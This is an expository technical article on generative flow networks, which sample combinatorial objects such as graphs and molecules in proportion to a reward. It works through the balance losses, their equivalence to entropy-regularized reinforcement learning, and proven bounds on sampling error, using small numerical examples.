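# Neural samplers that draw combinatorial objects in proportion to reward

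## What it means to sample in proportion to reward

A combinatorial object is a discrete structure assembled from parts, such as a graph, a sequence, a set or a plan. Many problems in science and engineering come with a way to score such objects. For example, software can estimate how tightly a candidate drug molecule will bind to a protein, and a statistician can compute how well a diagram of causes and effects fits a table of data. Most algorithms search for the object with the highest score. A smaller family of methods draws objects at random, so that an object with twice the score is drawn twice as often. Since 2021, the best-known neural networks for this task have been generative flow networks, or GFlowNets.

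The formal statement is short. Each finished object x has a reward R(x), a non-negative number. The paper that introduced GFlowNets, by Bengio, Jain and colleagues (2021), *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation*, set the task of building x with probability

R(x) / Z, where Z is the sum of R over all objects.

Z is the normalizing constant. Dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Physicists call the same sum a partition function.

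### Three ways to use a scored list

Suppose there are only four objects, with rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4. Then Z is 10, and the target probabilities are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Drawing in proportion to reward gives an average reward of 3. A uniform draw gives each object a chance of 0.25 and averages 2.5, while a procedure that always returns the best object averages 4. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a program to earn as much reward as it can, so its optimum is to return only the highest-reward object, as Zykova-Myzina, Gritsaev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling*.

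A temperature T connects the three procedures. If the raw score can be any number, a common choice of reward is R(x) = exp(score/T). Halving T squares every reward, so rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 become 1, 4, 9 and 16, and the fourth object's probability rises from 0.4 to 0.53. Dividing the original T by ten raises the original rewards to the tenth power, and that probability becomes about 0.95. At very high temperatures the draw is almost uniform.

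The number of objects matters as much as their rewards. If one object has reward 1,000 and a million others each have reward 1, a perfect proportional sampler draws the first object only about once in a thousand tries, because the others have a total reward of a million. Drawing mostly good objects from a large space therefore requires a low temperature, which makes the target distribution harder to sample.

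### Reasons to want a spread of draws

One reason to want varied candidates is that scores are often wrong. In drug design, as Jain, Deleu and colleagues (2023) explain in *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, an estimate of binding strength contains errors, and even a correct estimate leaves out much of what matters in a human body. A molecule chosen for binding alone may also attach to other proteins and be toxic, and near-copies of it will probably share the flaw. Laboratories also tend to test candidates in large batches over a few rounds, so a batch spread over several chemical families is more useful than a hundred variations on one. Diversity protects against scoring errors only if the errors differ between families. Bengio, Jain and colleagues acknowledged that batch Bayesian optimization can also produce a varied batch. They argued that their method scales better because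 its computing time grows linearly with batch size, while methods that compare candidates in pairs need at least quadratic time.

Bayesian inference gives a stricter reason to sample in proportion to reward. Let x be a hypothesis, and let R(x) be its prior probability times the probability it assigns to the data. By Bayes' rule, R(x)/Z is the posterior probability of the hypothesis, so the sampler draws each hypothesis as often as the evidence warrants. A drug designer can work with rough proportions, but Bayesian inference needs accurate ones because the sampling frequencies serve as estimates of the posterior probabilities. Jain and colleagues give the example of two correlated quantities, A and B. Passive observation generally cannot show whether A causes B or B causes A. A method that returns one best causal diagram has to pick arbitrarily, and whoever relies on it may act on the wrong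 one. With equal priors, a posterior sampler returns each diagram half the time.

The last reason is caution about optimization itself. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of work by its researcher Jessica Taylor, gives the example of a program that maximizes its stock market winnings without regard for whether it causes a crash. Taylor's proposal, the quantilizer, picks at random among the better plans from a trusted source instead of taking the best one. Proportional sampling limits optimization in a somewhat similar way. On the four-object list, always returning the best object makes it 4 times as likely as under a uniform draw, while sampling in proportion to reward makes it 1.6 times as likely. This limit depends on the temperature T, and dividing T by ten raises the factor from 1.6 to 3.8.

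### Lists too long to write down

With four objects, we can add up the rewards and pick one by rolling a ten-sided die. Real problems often have too many objects to list. A causal diagram, for example, is a directed graph without cycles, and Deleu (2024), in *Generative Flow Networks*, puts the number of such graphs at about 10^18 for ten nodes and 10^72 for twenty. A computer that scored a billion graphs a second would need about thirty years for the ten-node graphs and more than 10^55 years for the twenty-node graphs. Jain and colleagues cite an estimate of 10^60 feasible small molecules.

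Sometimes the structure of a problem makes listing unnecessary. A graph can have exponentially many spanning trees, which are sets of edges that join all the nodes without forming a loop, but fast algorithms can draw one uniformly without error. In *Perfect sampling from rapidly mixing Markov chains*, Göbel, Liu and colleagues (2024) extended exact sampling to perfect matchings in two-sided graphs (ways of pairing every node on one side with a node on the other), though their bound on the running time grows as roughly the fifteenth power of the number of nodes.

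No such shortcut is likely to exist in general. Computing Z exactly can be #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula, as *Pirogov–Sinai Theory Beyond Lattices* (2024) notes. Approximating Z is often easier, but it is closely tied to approximate sampling. Given the total reward of all the objects that begin with each possible first part, a sampler could choose the first part in proportion to those totals, then repeat the step for each later part until the object is finished. For problems where fixing one part leaves a smaller problem of the same type, approximate sampling and approximating Z are equivalent up to polynomial time. *Near-Optimal Parallel Approximate Counting via Sampling* (Harris, Kolmogorov and colleagues, 2026) starts from this classic result and also notes that both tasks become intractable in some models. In one family of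 such models, each node of a graph takes one of two values and neighbours tend to take different values. Past a known threshold, no efficient algorithm is expected for these models.

Those limits also apply to neural networks. If standard conjectures about computation are true, no training method can be both fast and accurate for every reward function. The case for a learned sampler therefore depends on the reward having some regularity that a network can learn.

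### Paying once instead of every time

The traditional tool is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). In its best-known version, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, the program starts from an object and proposes a small random change, such as adding or removing one edge. If proposals are symmetric, it accepts a change from x to x′ with probability R(x′)/R(x), or with certainty when x′ has the higher reward. On the four-object list, the program accepts a proposed move from the object with reward 4 to the one with reward 1 with probability 1/4. Z appears in both target probabilities and cancels, so the program doesn't have to compute it. After enough steps, the current object's distribution is almost exactly the target.

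The difficulty is the number of steps the chain needs. Rewards often have several modes, which are regions of high-reward objects separated by low-reward ones. A chain that makes small changes has to cross a low-reward region to get from one mode to another. *On Generalization for Generative Flow Networks* (2024) states that the chance of crossing is exponentially small in the number of steps between the modes. If a crossing required ten steps in a row, each with a one in ten chance, it would have a one in ten billion chance. Successive states also resemble each other, so independent draws require a long wait between them or a fresh chain for each.

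A learned sampler does this work during training, which is called amortization. *GFlowNet Foundations* (Bengio, Lahlou and colleagues, 2021) describes how the trained network then builds each object from scratch in one short pass, independently of earlier draws. Training is worthwhile only when a user needs many draws. If it takes as much computation as running 10,000 chains, a user who needs only fifty samples is better off running the chains.

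Amortization also lets a network generalize. Jain and colleagues imagine three known modes at three corners of a grid square. A network might predict another mode at the fourth corner, while an MCMC chain does not use what it has already visited to predict where other modes are. But *GFlowNet Foundations* acknowledges that training would be just as intractable as MCMC if the modes shared no structure to learn from. A trained network does not have to cross low-reward regions to move between modes, but it still has to encounter the modes during training, so Bengio stresses exploration in *GFlowNets for Bayesian Inference*.

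Another disadvantage of a neural sampler is that drawing more samples does not correct the errors that remain when training stops, whereas running a Markov chain for longer brings it closer to the target distribution, at least in principle.

### How wrong is a sampler?

A sampler is calibrated if it draws objects with frequencies that match their target probabilities. Calibration doesn't measure whether the rewards are any good. The simplest measure of miscalibration is total variation distance (TV), which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the sampler's probabilities and the target probabilities. TV is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no objects in common.

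A trained network might draw the four objects with frequencies 0, 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The differences from the target are 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2, so the TV is 0.3. This is a small case of mode collapse, in which a sampler puts almost all its probability on a few modes and misses others.

| Procedure | Frequencies | Average reward | Objects never drawn | TV from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw in proportion to reward | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |
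| Return the best | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 4.0 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Draw uniformly | 0.25 each | 2.5 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Collapsed network | 0, 0, 0.4, 0.6 | 3.6 | 2 | 0.3 |

The collapsed network has a higher average reward than a perfect sampler, but its TV is worse than that of a uniform draw, which ignores reward. So it helps to check separately whether a sampler finds good objects, whether it finds all kinds of them, and whether it draws them at the right frequencies. The collapsed network finds good objects, but it misses some kinds and gets the frequencies wrong. The uniform draw reaches every kind of object but also gets the frequencies wrong.

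A second common measure, the KL divergence, is the average log-ratio of one distribution to another, with the average taken under the first. Its value can change greatly when the two are swapped. Averaged under the collapsed network, the divergence is 0.4 ln(0.4/0.3) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.36. Averaged under the target, it is infinite, because the target gives positive probability to two objects that the network never draws. *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) gives the example of fitting a single bell curve to a target with two peaks. Minimizing the divergence averaged under the target puts the curve between the peaks, while minimizing it averaged under the model puts the curve on top of one peak. Many training methods minimize the version averaged under the model because it needs draws only from the model. *Beyond ELBOs*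 (Blessing, Jia and colleagues, 2024) explains how this can lead to mode collapse.

Checks based on a sampler's own draws share the weakness. A standard one, the effective sample size, gives each draw the weight w = R(x)/q(x), where q(x) is the sampler's probability of drawing x. It then divides the square of the average of w by the average of w², so equal weights give the maximum score of 1. The collapsed network scores 0.997 and the uniform draw only 0.83, even though the collapsed network is the one that misses objects. Xu (2026), in *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect*, found the same problem on a larger scale, with continuous targets. A sampler that reproduced one of eight peaks scored about 0.99 while missing 87% of the target's probability. Trained networks that reached two of the eight scored between 0.91 and 0.97 and missed 78 to 87%.

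Xu splits the missing probability into a part that belongs to modes the sampler never enters and a part due to wrong proportions among the modes it reaches. Different checks detect the two parts. The average weight estimates Z. For the collapsed network it is 7 instead of 10, which reveals the missing 30% if the true Z is known. For the uniform draw it is exactly 10, so it doesn't detect the wrong proportions.

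A sampler can reach every object and still keep drawing them in the wrong proportions. In *Path-dependent Discrete Amortized Inference*, da Silva, Whitammer and Lahlou (2026) constructed a tiny problem with two possible final graphs, in which a common type of network cannot tell apart the two edges that lead to them. The network therefore draws each graph half the time, whatever the rewards. If the target probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the TV is 0.4, and more training will not reduce it. The error is easy to spot here because both target probabilities are known. Computing the TV directly requires the target probability of every object, and therefore a full list of the objects.

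## How a generative flow network learns to sample

A GFlowNet builds each object in small steps, so it doesn't have to list every possible object. At each step it chooses only among the parts that could come next. It must learn probabilities for these choices that make finished objects appear in proportion to their rewards.

### Many ways to build the same object

Researchers call a partial object a state. An arrow runs from state s to state s′ if one building step turns s into s′, which makes s a parent of s′ and s′ a child of s. Steps only add parts, so no path returns to a state it has left, and the states and arrows form a directed acyclic graph. The graph begins at the empty object and ends at the finished ones, and a path from the empty object to a finished one is called a trajectory.

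Adding the same action to the same partial object must always give the same result. Deleu, Nouri and colleagues (2024) note in *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments* that there is no agreed way to guarantee correct sampling when steps have random results and objects have several trajectories. Writing out a plan meets this requirement even if the plan's effects in the world are uncertain, because adding an action to a written plan always produces the same longer plan.

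A problem from graph theory shows the main difficulty. An independent set is a set of vertices in which no two are neighbours, and it is maximal if no other vertex can join it. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Let the Flows Tell*, build maximal independent sets one vertex at a time. All vertices start undecided. Each step adds one undecided vertex to the set and rules out its neighbours, and the process ends when no vertex is undecided. This always produces a maximal independent set. The reward is R = exp(size), where size is the number of vertices in the set.

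In the path graph 1–2–3, vertex 2 is a neighbour of both 1 and 3, so choosing it first rules out the other two and finishes the object {2}. Choosing 1 first rules out only 2, and the next step adds 3. Choosing 3 first likewise leads to adding 1. Three trajectories therefore produce two finished objects, {2} and {1,3}. Their rewards are e ≈ 2.718 and e² ≈ 7.389, which sum to Z ≈ 10.107, so the target probabilities are 0.269 for {2} and 0.731 for {1,3}.

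A forward policy gives the probability of each possible next step from each state. Here only the start has more than one child, so three probabilities define the policy. An untrained policy that picks each vertex a third of the time builds {1,3} with probability 0.667, which happens to be fairly close to the target.

Making each trajectory's probability proportional to the reward of its final object gives a worse sampler than the untrained policy, with a TV of 0.114 from the target instead of 0.064. The three trajectories have weights of 2.718, 7.389 and 7.389, and the last two both end at {1,3}, so {1,3} comes up with probability 14.778/17.496, or 0.845.

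In the paper that introduced GFlowNets, Bengio and colleagues proved more generally that a policy of this kind draws x in proportion to n(x)R(x), where n(x) is the number of trajectories that lead to x. The bias can grow very quickly with the size of the object. An independent set of k vertices has k! building orders, so the policy would draw a ten-vertex set ten times as often, relative to a nine-vertex set, as their rewards warrant. Large molecules would likewise crowd out small ones because there are more ways to assemble them.

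The bias disappears if all objects have the same number of trajectories, because the common factor cancels. Text written from left to right meets this condition, since each string has exactly one trajectory.

### Probability as flow

Bengio and colleagues treated unnormalized probability as something like water running through pipes. Each arrow carries a positive flow F(s → s′), and the flow F(s) of a state is the total that passes through it. There are two conditions. At every state between the start and the finished objects, the flow in must equal the flow out. At every finished object x, the flow in must equal R(x). The forward policy then follows each arrow in proportion to its flow:

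P_F(s′ | s) = F(s → s′) / F(s).

These conditions are enough to guarantee sampling in proportion to reward. To see why, call the start s₀ and suppose that the policy visits each parent s of some state s′ with probability F(s)/F(s₀). This is true of the start itself, which every trajectory visits. The probability of arriving at s′ by way of s is then

[F(s) / F(s₀)] × [F(s → s′) / F(s)] = F(s → s′) / F(s₀).

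Adding this over all the parents gives F(s′)/F(s₀), so the same rule holds for s′, and by repetition for every state in the graph. For a finished object, the rule gives a probability of R(x)/F(s₀). Each trajectory ends at exactly one finished object, so these probabilities add to one. The total flow out of the start, F(s₀), must therefore equal Z, so nobody has to compute Z in advance.

In the path-graph example, a flow of 2.718 must reach {2}, and 7.389 must reach {1,3}. The two conditions leave open how much of the 7.389 comes through {1} and how much through {3}. A backward policy settles this. It gives the probability P_B(s | s′) that the last step into s′ came from the parent s, which is the share of the flow into s′ that arrives from s. A backward policy of one half per order sends 3.695 along each route:

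| Trajectory | Reward | Probability if weighted by reward alone | Backward probability | Reward × backward probability | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start → {2} | 2.718 | 0.155 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.269 |
| start → {1} → {1,3} | 7.389 | 0.422 | 1/2 | 3.695 | 0.366 |
| start → {3} → {1,3} | 7.389 | 0.422 | 1/2 | 3.695 | 0.366 |

The forward policy now picks vertex 2 with probability 0.269 and each of the others with probability 0.366. The two routes to {1,3} together have the correct probability of 0.731.

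Backward probabilities other than one half also work. With a backward policy of 0.9 and 0.1, the forward policy picks vertex 1 with probability 0.658 and vertex 3 with probability 0.073, which again add up to 0.731. The backward probabilities of all the trajectories that lead to an object add up to one, so they divide its reward among the trajectories without changing the total. For each backward policy, exactly one flow matches the rewards, as *Trajectory balance* (Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues, 2022) explains.

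The choice of backward policy can still affect how easy the forward policy is to learn. A common option is to give all parents equal probability. Another is to train the backward policy along with the forward one, which can speed up training. Whitammer and colleagues point out that training the backward policy is awkward for molecules, because the network's output should not depend on how the program represents the molecule, which is hard to enforce.

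### The balance losses

Realistic problems have far too many arrows to work out the flow by hand, so a neural network estimates it. A balance loss measures how far the estimates are from satisfying the conditions. Each of the three common versions is the squared logarithm of a ratio that should equal one.

Flow matching, the original loss, compares the flows into and out of a single state:

L_FM(s) = ( log [ total flow into s / total flow out of s ] )².

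For a finished object, R(x) replaces the outgoing flow. The loss uses logarithms because flows near the start can be exponentially larger than flows near the end, so a loss based on plain differences would depend almost entirely on the early states. With logarithms, a 10% error counts about the same at every state.

Detailed balance, which comes from *GFlowNet Foundations*, compares two estimates of the flow along a single arrow:

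L_DB(s → s′) = ( log [ F(s) P_F(s′ | s) / ( F(s′) P_B(s | s′) ) ] )².

The numerator is the flow of the parent times the share that goes to the child. The denominator is the flow of the child times the share that came from the parent. If the child s′ is a finished object, its reward R(s′) replaces its flow F(s′). Unlike flow matching, this loss does not require summing over all the parents and children of a state.

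Trajectory balance, which Whitammer and colleagues introduced, covers a whole trajectory τ that ends at x:

L_TB(τ) = ( log [ Z_θ P_F(τ) / ( R(x) P_B(τ | x) ) ] )².

Here P_F(τ) is the product of the forward probabilities along the trajectory, P_B(τ | x) is the product of the backward probabilities, and Z_θ is a single trainable number that estimates Z. If the loss is zero for every trajectory, then Z_θ P_F(τ) = R(x) P_B(τ | x). When we sum this equation over the trajectories that lead to x, the left side becomes Z_θ times the probability of drawing x, and the right side becomes R(x) because the backward probabilities add up to one. The sampler therefore draws x in proportion to R(x).

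*Learning GFlowNets From Partial Episodes For Improved Convergence And Stability* (Madan, Rector-Brooks and colleagues, 2022) introduces subtrajectory balance, which applies the same kind of equation to every stretch of a trajectory. The method weights a stretch of length k by λᵏ, so a λ near zero gives detailed balance and a very large λ gives trajectory balance.

| Loss | What the network outputs | What one term of the loss covers |
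|---|---|---|
| Flow matching | A flow for each arrow | One state |
| Detailed balance | A flow for each state, a forward policy and a backward policy | One step |
| Trajectory balance | A forward policy, a backward policy and one number, Z_θ | A complete trajectory |
| Subtrajectory balance | The same as for detailed balance | Any stretch of a trajectory |

With a fixed backward policy, the network doesn't have to output one.

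All of these losses have the same solution, but they differ in how quickly and steadily training approaches it. With flow matching and detailed balance, the true reward enters only at the last step. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in *GFlowNet Foundations* that an error there takes many updates to affect the probabilities of the early steps, especially if trajectories are long. Trajectory balance includes every step in a single squared error, so one finished object changes all of them at once. This makes training noisier, because the update for an early step depends on every step after it. Madan and colleagues found evidence of this trade-off in their experiments and proposed intermediate values of λ as a compromise. For large graph problems, where trajectories are very long, Zhang and colleagues returned to training on single steps, with extra learning signals along the way.

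### The training loop

In each round of training with trajectory balance, the program draws a trajectory from the current forward policy, or from a flattened version of it that tries unlikely steps more often. It computes the reward of the finished object, then the loss, and changes the network's parameters slightly to reduce the loss. It repeats this with new trajectories until the average loss stops falling.

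Suppose that, before an update on the path graph, the forward policy still picks each vertex a third of the time, Z_θ already has the correct value of 10.107, and the backward policy gives each order of building {1,3} probability one half. For the trajectory that ends at {2}, the ratio inside the logarithm is 10.107 × 0.333 / 2.718, or 1.24. This is above one, so the update makes the trajectory less likely. For each route to {1,3}, the ratio is 10.107 × 0.333 / 3.695, or 0.91, so the update makes the route more likely. The ratios all equal one when the trajectory to {2} has probability 0.269 and each route to {1,3} has probability 0.366.

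If Z_θ starts at 1 instead, the ratios are 0.12 and 0.09. All three are too low, but the three probabilities cannot all rise together, so training also has to raise Z_θ. Whitammer and colleagues found that it helps to train the logarithm of Z_θ and to give it a higher learning rate than the rest of the network.

### Why other policies' trajectories need no reweighting

A generative flow network can train off-policy, which means it can learn from trajectories that its current policy didn't generate. These can come from an older version of the network or from a more random policy. A program can also start with a known high-reward object and use the backward policy to take it apart step by step. Reversing those steps gives a trajectory that ends at the object.

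Many other methods have to correct for such a mismatch. If a method minimizes a KL divergence averaged under its own sampler but takes its trajectories from another policy, it must weight each trajectory by the ratio of its probability under the sampler to its probability under the other policy. This ratio compounds over the steps. If the sampler is 1.2 times as likely as the other policy to take each of 50 steps, the trajectory's weight is about 9,100. A few trajectories can then dominate the estimate and make it very noisy.

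A balance loss needs no such weights. *GFlowNets and Variational Inference* (2022) explains that each trajectory has its own squared loss, and all of these losses can be zero at the same time. The policy that supplies the trajectories only determines how much each loss counts in the total, so changing the policy does not move the minimum as long as every trajectory keeps a positive probability. Bengio and colleagues proved a similar result for flow matching in the original paper.

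The argument depends on two conditions, and both can fail in practice. One is that the network is flexible enough to bring all the losses to zero. If it isn't, the weights matter, because they determine which errors training reduces and which it leaves.

The other condition is that the training trajectories cover everything the sampler needs to get right. If training on the path graph never includes the trajectory to {2}, some incorrect samplers have zero loss on the two remaining trajectories. One has a Z_θ of 7.389 and a forward policy that picks vertices 1 and 3 with probability 0.5 each, so it never draws {2}. Another has a Z_θ of 100 and picks vertices 1 and 3 with probability 0.037 each, so it draws {2} 93% of the time. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore include a coverage ratio in the error bound they prove in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*.

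This is why most training schemes add some randomness. In their molecule experiments, Bengio and colleagues followed the learned policy with probability 0.95 and chose uniformly among the allowed steps with probability 0.05. In a large space, some trajectories are still so unlikely that training will never include them, even though their probability is positive.

*GFlowNets and Variational Inference* shows that if all the trajectories come from the current forward policy, the average gradient of the trajectory balance loss for that policy is exactly twice the gradient of a KL divergence between trajectory distributions. This divergence is averaged under the sampler, which is the direction that can cause mode collapse. In this setting, the main benefit of trajectory balance over minimizing the divergence directly is that Z_θ reduces the noise in the gradient. Off-policy training is therefore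 a likely reason when GFlowNets find more modes than methods that minimize this divergence.

### Reinforcement learning with a corrected reward

Building an object step by step for a reward at the end is also the standard set-up of reinforcement learning, but an ordinary reinforcement learner would end up always building {1,3}. Entropy-regularized reinforcement learning also rewards randomness. At every step, it adds a bonus equal to a coefficient λ (unrelated to the λ in subtrajectory balance) times the entropy of the policy's choice, which measures how spread out the choice is. The best policy then follows each trajectory with probability proportional to exp(total reward / λ).

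If λ is 1 and the learner receives log R(x) when it finishes x, each trajectory has a probability proportional to R(x). This is the biased policy that builds {1,3} with probability 0.845. *GFlowNet Foundations* therefore concludes that the two approaches are equivalent only if each object has a single trajectory.

Tiapkin, Naumov and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL*, showed that the equivalence holds in general once the reward is corrected. The correction adds log P_B(s | s′), which is zero or negative, to the reward for each building step from s to s′. In the example, it adds log(1/2), or −0.693, to the reward for the step into {1,3}. The total reward for each route to {1,3} is 2 − 0.693 = 1.307, and exp(1.307) = 3.695, the flow in the table above. The probabilities of the two routes again add up to 0.731.

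The two kinds of algorithm also learn matching quantities. In this variant of reinforcement learning, the value of a state is the total reward, including entropy bonuses, that a learner can expect from there on. Tiapkin and colleagues proved that the value of each state under the best policy equals the logarithm of its flow. The value of {1} is 1.307, or log 3.695, and the value of the start is 2.313, or log 10.107.

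The extra rewards give the correct probabilities only if they are multiplied by the coefficient λ. If λ is 0.5 and the extra rewards are left unscaled, each trajectory has a weight of (R × P_B)², and the best policy builds {1,3} with probability 0.787 instead of 0.881, the correct value for a reward of R².

Several GFlowNet losses are equivalent to existing reinforcement learning algorithms. Detailed balance corresponds to soft Q-learning, which estimates the value of each possible step. Trajectory balance, when trained on the sampler's own trajectories, corresponds to a policy gradient method, which adjusts the policy directly. Deleu and colleagues proved that subtrajectory balance is the same as path consistency learning, a 2017 algorithm, apart from a constant factor in the loss. They also showed that the correction works for any backward policy and that only its total along the trajectory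 matters, so a designer can spread it over the steps in different ways.

Their experiments support the pairing. On six datasets of biological sequences, they trained samplers to draw evolutionary trees that require few mutations. They then measured the correlation between a tree's log-probability and its score. A perfect sampler would have a correlation of 1. Trajectory balance and path consistency learning never differed by more than 0.05, and neither did detailed balance and soft Q-learning. Differences between the two pairs were sometimes much larger. On one dataset, trajectory balance reached 0.58 and detailed balance 0.86. So whether the loss applied to whole trajectories or single steps mattered more than whether the algorithm came from the GFlowNet or reinforcement learning literature.

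The equivalence also changes how to read some early comparisons. In the original GFlowNet paper, two standard reinforcement learning algorithms matched the target distribution on a grid less closely than the GFlowNet did. Tiapkin and colleagues point out that those algorithms ran without the extra rewards and with unsuitable entropy coefficients, so they were converging to a biased distribution. With the corrected reward and a fixed, uniform backward policy, a variant of soft Q-learning learned grid problems faster than trajectory, detailed or subtrajectory balance. When the balance methods also learned their backward policies, subtrajectory balance did better in some cases. Tiapkin's construction needs a fixed backward policy, so it doesn't explain the results with a learned one.

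*Evaluating GFlowNet from Partial Episodes for Stable and Flexible Policy-Based Training* (Niu, Wu and Qian, 2026) uses a balance condition to train the value estimator in a policy gradient method. The method can then train its backward policy and use trajectories from other policies.

GFlowNet training is therefore reinforcement learning, with familiar difficulties such as exploration and assigning credit to early steps, but it has a different optimum. Tiapkin and colleagues proved that a policy's expected total reward, including entropy bonuses, is log Z minus the KL divergence of its trajectory distribution from the target one. On the path graph, the target policy scores 2.313 and the untrained uniform policy scores 2.303. A policy that always builds the best object, {1,3}, starting with either vertex equally often, scores only 2.000, so training moves the network away from such a policy.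 Lowering the temperature weakens this effect, and at a fifth of the original temperature the target probability of {1,3} is 0.993.

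## What proofs say about an imperfectly trained sampler

If a balance loss is zero on every trajectory, the sampler draws objects exactly in proportion to reward. In practice, training ends with a small positive average loss, measured only on the trajectories used in training. Several groups have proved bounds on how far such a sampler can be from its target, under various conditions.

### A single error in a balanced network

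The simplest case is a network that is correct except in one place. Da Silva, Alves and colleagues (2025), in *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?*, start from a perfectly balanced network, add an excess flow δ at one state and send all of it to one child. The excess then runs through that child's branch to the finished objects. They proved that

[δ / (F + δ)] × (1 − π_branch) ≤ TV ≤ [δ / (F + δ)] × (1 − π_min).

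Here F is the original total flow, π_branch is the combined target probability of all the objects in the branch, and π_min is the target probability of the least likely one.

Suppose the total flow is 100, δ is 5, and the branch holds 20% of the target. The first factor is 5/105, or 0.048, so the TV is between 0.038 and 0.048. It equals the lower bound if the excess spreads over the branch in proportion to the target. The branch's probability then rises from 0.2 to 25/105, or 0.238, and everything outside it becomes less likely. The TV equals the upper bound if all the excess goes to the branch's least likely object.

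Both bounds depend mainly on δ as a share of the total flow, so the same percentage error does more damage where more flow passes. In this example, the excess is 25% of the branch's original flow of 20. A 25% excess on a late arrow that carries a flow of 0.2 to a single object gives a δ of only 0.05 and a TV of 0.0005, about 1/76 of the TV in the example. The balance losses penalize these two 25% errors about equally, even though errors near the start can do the most harm because arrows there usually carry the most flow.

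### From average loss to total error

A trained network has errors everywhere, and they can add up or cancel. Hu and colleagues proved a bound for this general case. For trajectory balance, let h(τ) be the logarithm inside the loss, which is zero when trajectory τ is balanced. Their L is half the usual trajectory balance loss, which is the average of h² over the training trajectories.

The bound also depends on which trajectories training uses. Let P\*(τ) be the correct probability of a trajectory, which is the target probability of its final object times the backward probability of the route. The sampler is wrong about τ by |P_F(τ) − P\*(τ)|. Dividing these errors by their total, c, turns them into a probability distribution ν. If training uses τ with probability μ(τ), the coverage ratio ρ is the largest value of ν(τ)/μ(τ). It is large when training rarely uses trajectories on which the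 sampler is badly wrong. With p for the sampler's distribution over finished objects and π for the target, the result is

KL(p‖π) + KL(π‖p) ≤ c √(2ρL).

The left side is the symmetric KL divergence, which is large if either distribution gives very little probability to something that is likely under the other. The same form of bound holds for flow matching and detailed balance, with states or arrows in place of trajectories.

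The proof has four steps:

1. Compare the trajectory distributions P_F and P\* instead of p and π. This can only overstate the divergence, because several trajectories may lead to the same object.
2. Write log(P_F/P\*) as h(τ) plus a constant that depends on the error in Z_θ. The symmetric KL divergence is the sum of (P_F − P\*) × log(P_F/P\*) over all trajectories. The differences P_F − P\* add up to zero, so the constant drops out.
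3. The remaining sum is at most c times the average of |h| under ν, which is at most c times the root mean square of h under ν.
4. Replace ν with the training distribution μ. This increases the mean square by a factor of at most ρ.

For trajectory balance, we can turn this into a bound on TV with Pinsker's inequality, which states that a KL divergence is at least twice the square of the TV. Let D be the TV between P_F and P\*. Then c equals 2D, and the symmetric divergence between the trajectory distributions is at least 4D². It follows that 4D² ≤ 2D √(2ρL). Since the TV between finished objects is no larger than D,

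TV ≤ ½ √(2ρL).

The table gives this bound for several values. TV can never exceed 1, so a larger bound carries no information.

| Loss L | ρ = 1 | ρ = 100 | ρ = 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.71 | 50 |
| 0.0001 | 0.007 | 0.07 | 5 |
| 0.00000002 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.07 |

The column for ρ = 1 shows the best possible case, where training uses each trajectory exactly in proportion to the sampler's error on it. Even then, guaranteeing a TV of 0.0001 requires a loss of about 2 × 10⁻⁸. Cutting the guaranteed error by a factor of ten always requires a loss a hundred times smaller.

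### A rarely visited mode

Two objects are enough to produce a ratio of 500,000. Suppose each has reward 1 and a single trajectory, the sampler draws the second with probability one in a million, training uses the sampler's own draws, and Z_θ is 1 instead of the correct 2. The TV is then almost exactly 0.5. The first trajectory is nearly balanced. For the second, h is log(10⁻⁶), or about −13.8, but this trajectory has so little weight in the average that L is only 0.0001. With ρ = 1, that loss would guarantee a TV below 0.01. But half of ν falls on the second trajectory, so ρ is 0.5/10⁻⁶, or 500,000, and the bound is about 5.

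A run of 100,000 draws would also have a 90% chance of missing the second object, and the measured loss would then be practically zero. If 5% of the training trajectories were chosen uniformly at random, ρ would fall to 20 and L would rise to about 2.4, so the error would be obvious. This works because there are only two objects. In a large space, random exploration can still miss a mode.

The average loss can even fall while the sampler gets worse. If the sampler drew the second object 1% of the time, L would be 0.106. Reducing that probability to one in a million makes the loss about a thousand times smaller, although the sampler moves further from its target. *Rethinking GFlowNet Training* (Dall'Antonia, Csillag and Mesquita, 2026) explains that this can happen because a network's parameters determine both the error on each trajectory and how often the sampler draws it. The full gradient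 of the average loss therefore includes a term that steers the sampler away from trajectories with large errors. Standard training omits this term by treating the sampling distribution as fixed during each update. The distribution still shifts between updates, so the loss may fall partly because the sampler draws those trajectories less often.

Dall'Antonia and colleagues propose reversing the sign of the omitted term and applying it only to trajectories that the sampler draws too rarely. They prove that this rule converges to the correct distribution in an idealized model where every trajectory has its own adjustable probability. However, the rule can act only on trajectories that appear at least occasionally during training.

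### Bounding the worst trajectory

The coverage ratio is unnecessary if the loss is small on every trajectory. In *Stable GFlowNets with Probabilistic Guarantees*, Lei, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) proved that if |h| never exceeds b, the TV is at most 1 − exp(−2b). For b = 0.1, which means every trajectory is balanced to within about 10%, this bound is 0.18. The argument in the previous proof gives a tighter bound for small b. The average of |h| under ν is also at most b, so 4D² ≤ 2Db and the TV is at most b/2, which is 0.05 for b = 0.1.

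When a sampler is trained with a loss on single steps, errors can build up along the trajectory. Lei and colleagues bound the total variation distance (TV) by 1 − exp(−2nb), where n is the largest number of steps and b is the error per step. With a 1% error per step over 50 steps, the TV can be at most 0.63.

Nobody can check every trajectory in a large space, so they also derived a test based on samples. It uses trajectories from both the sampler and the correct distribution P\*. If |h| is at most 0.02 on 1,000 trajectories from each, the TV is below 0.05 with 95% confidence, regardless of the size of the space. However, the test needs draws from the target, which the network was supposed to provide.

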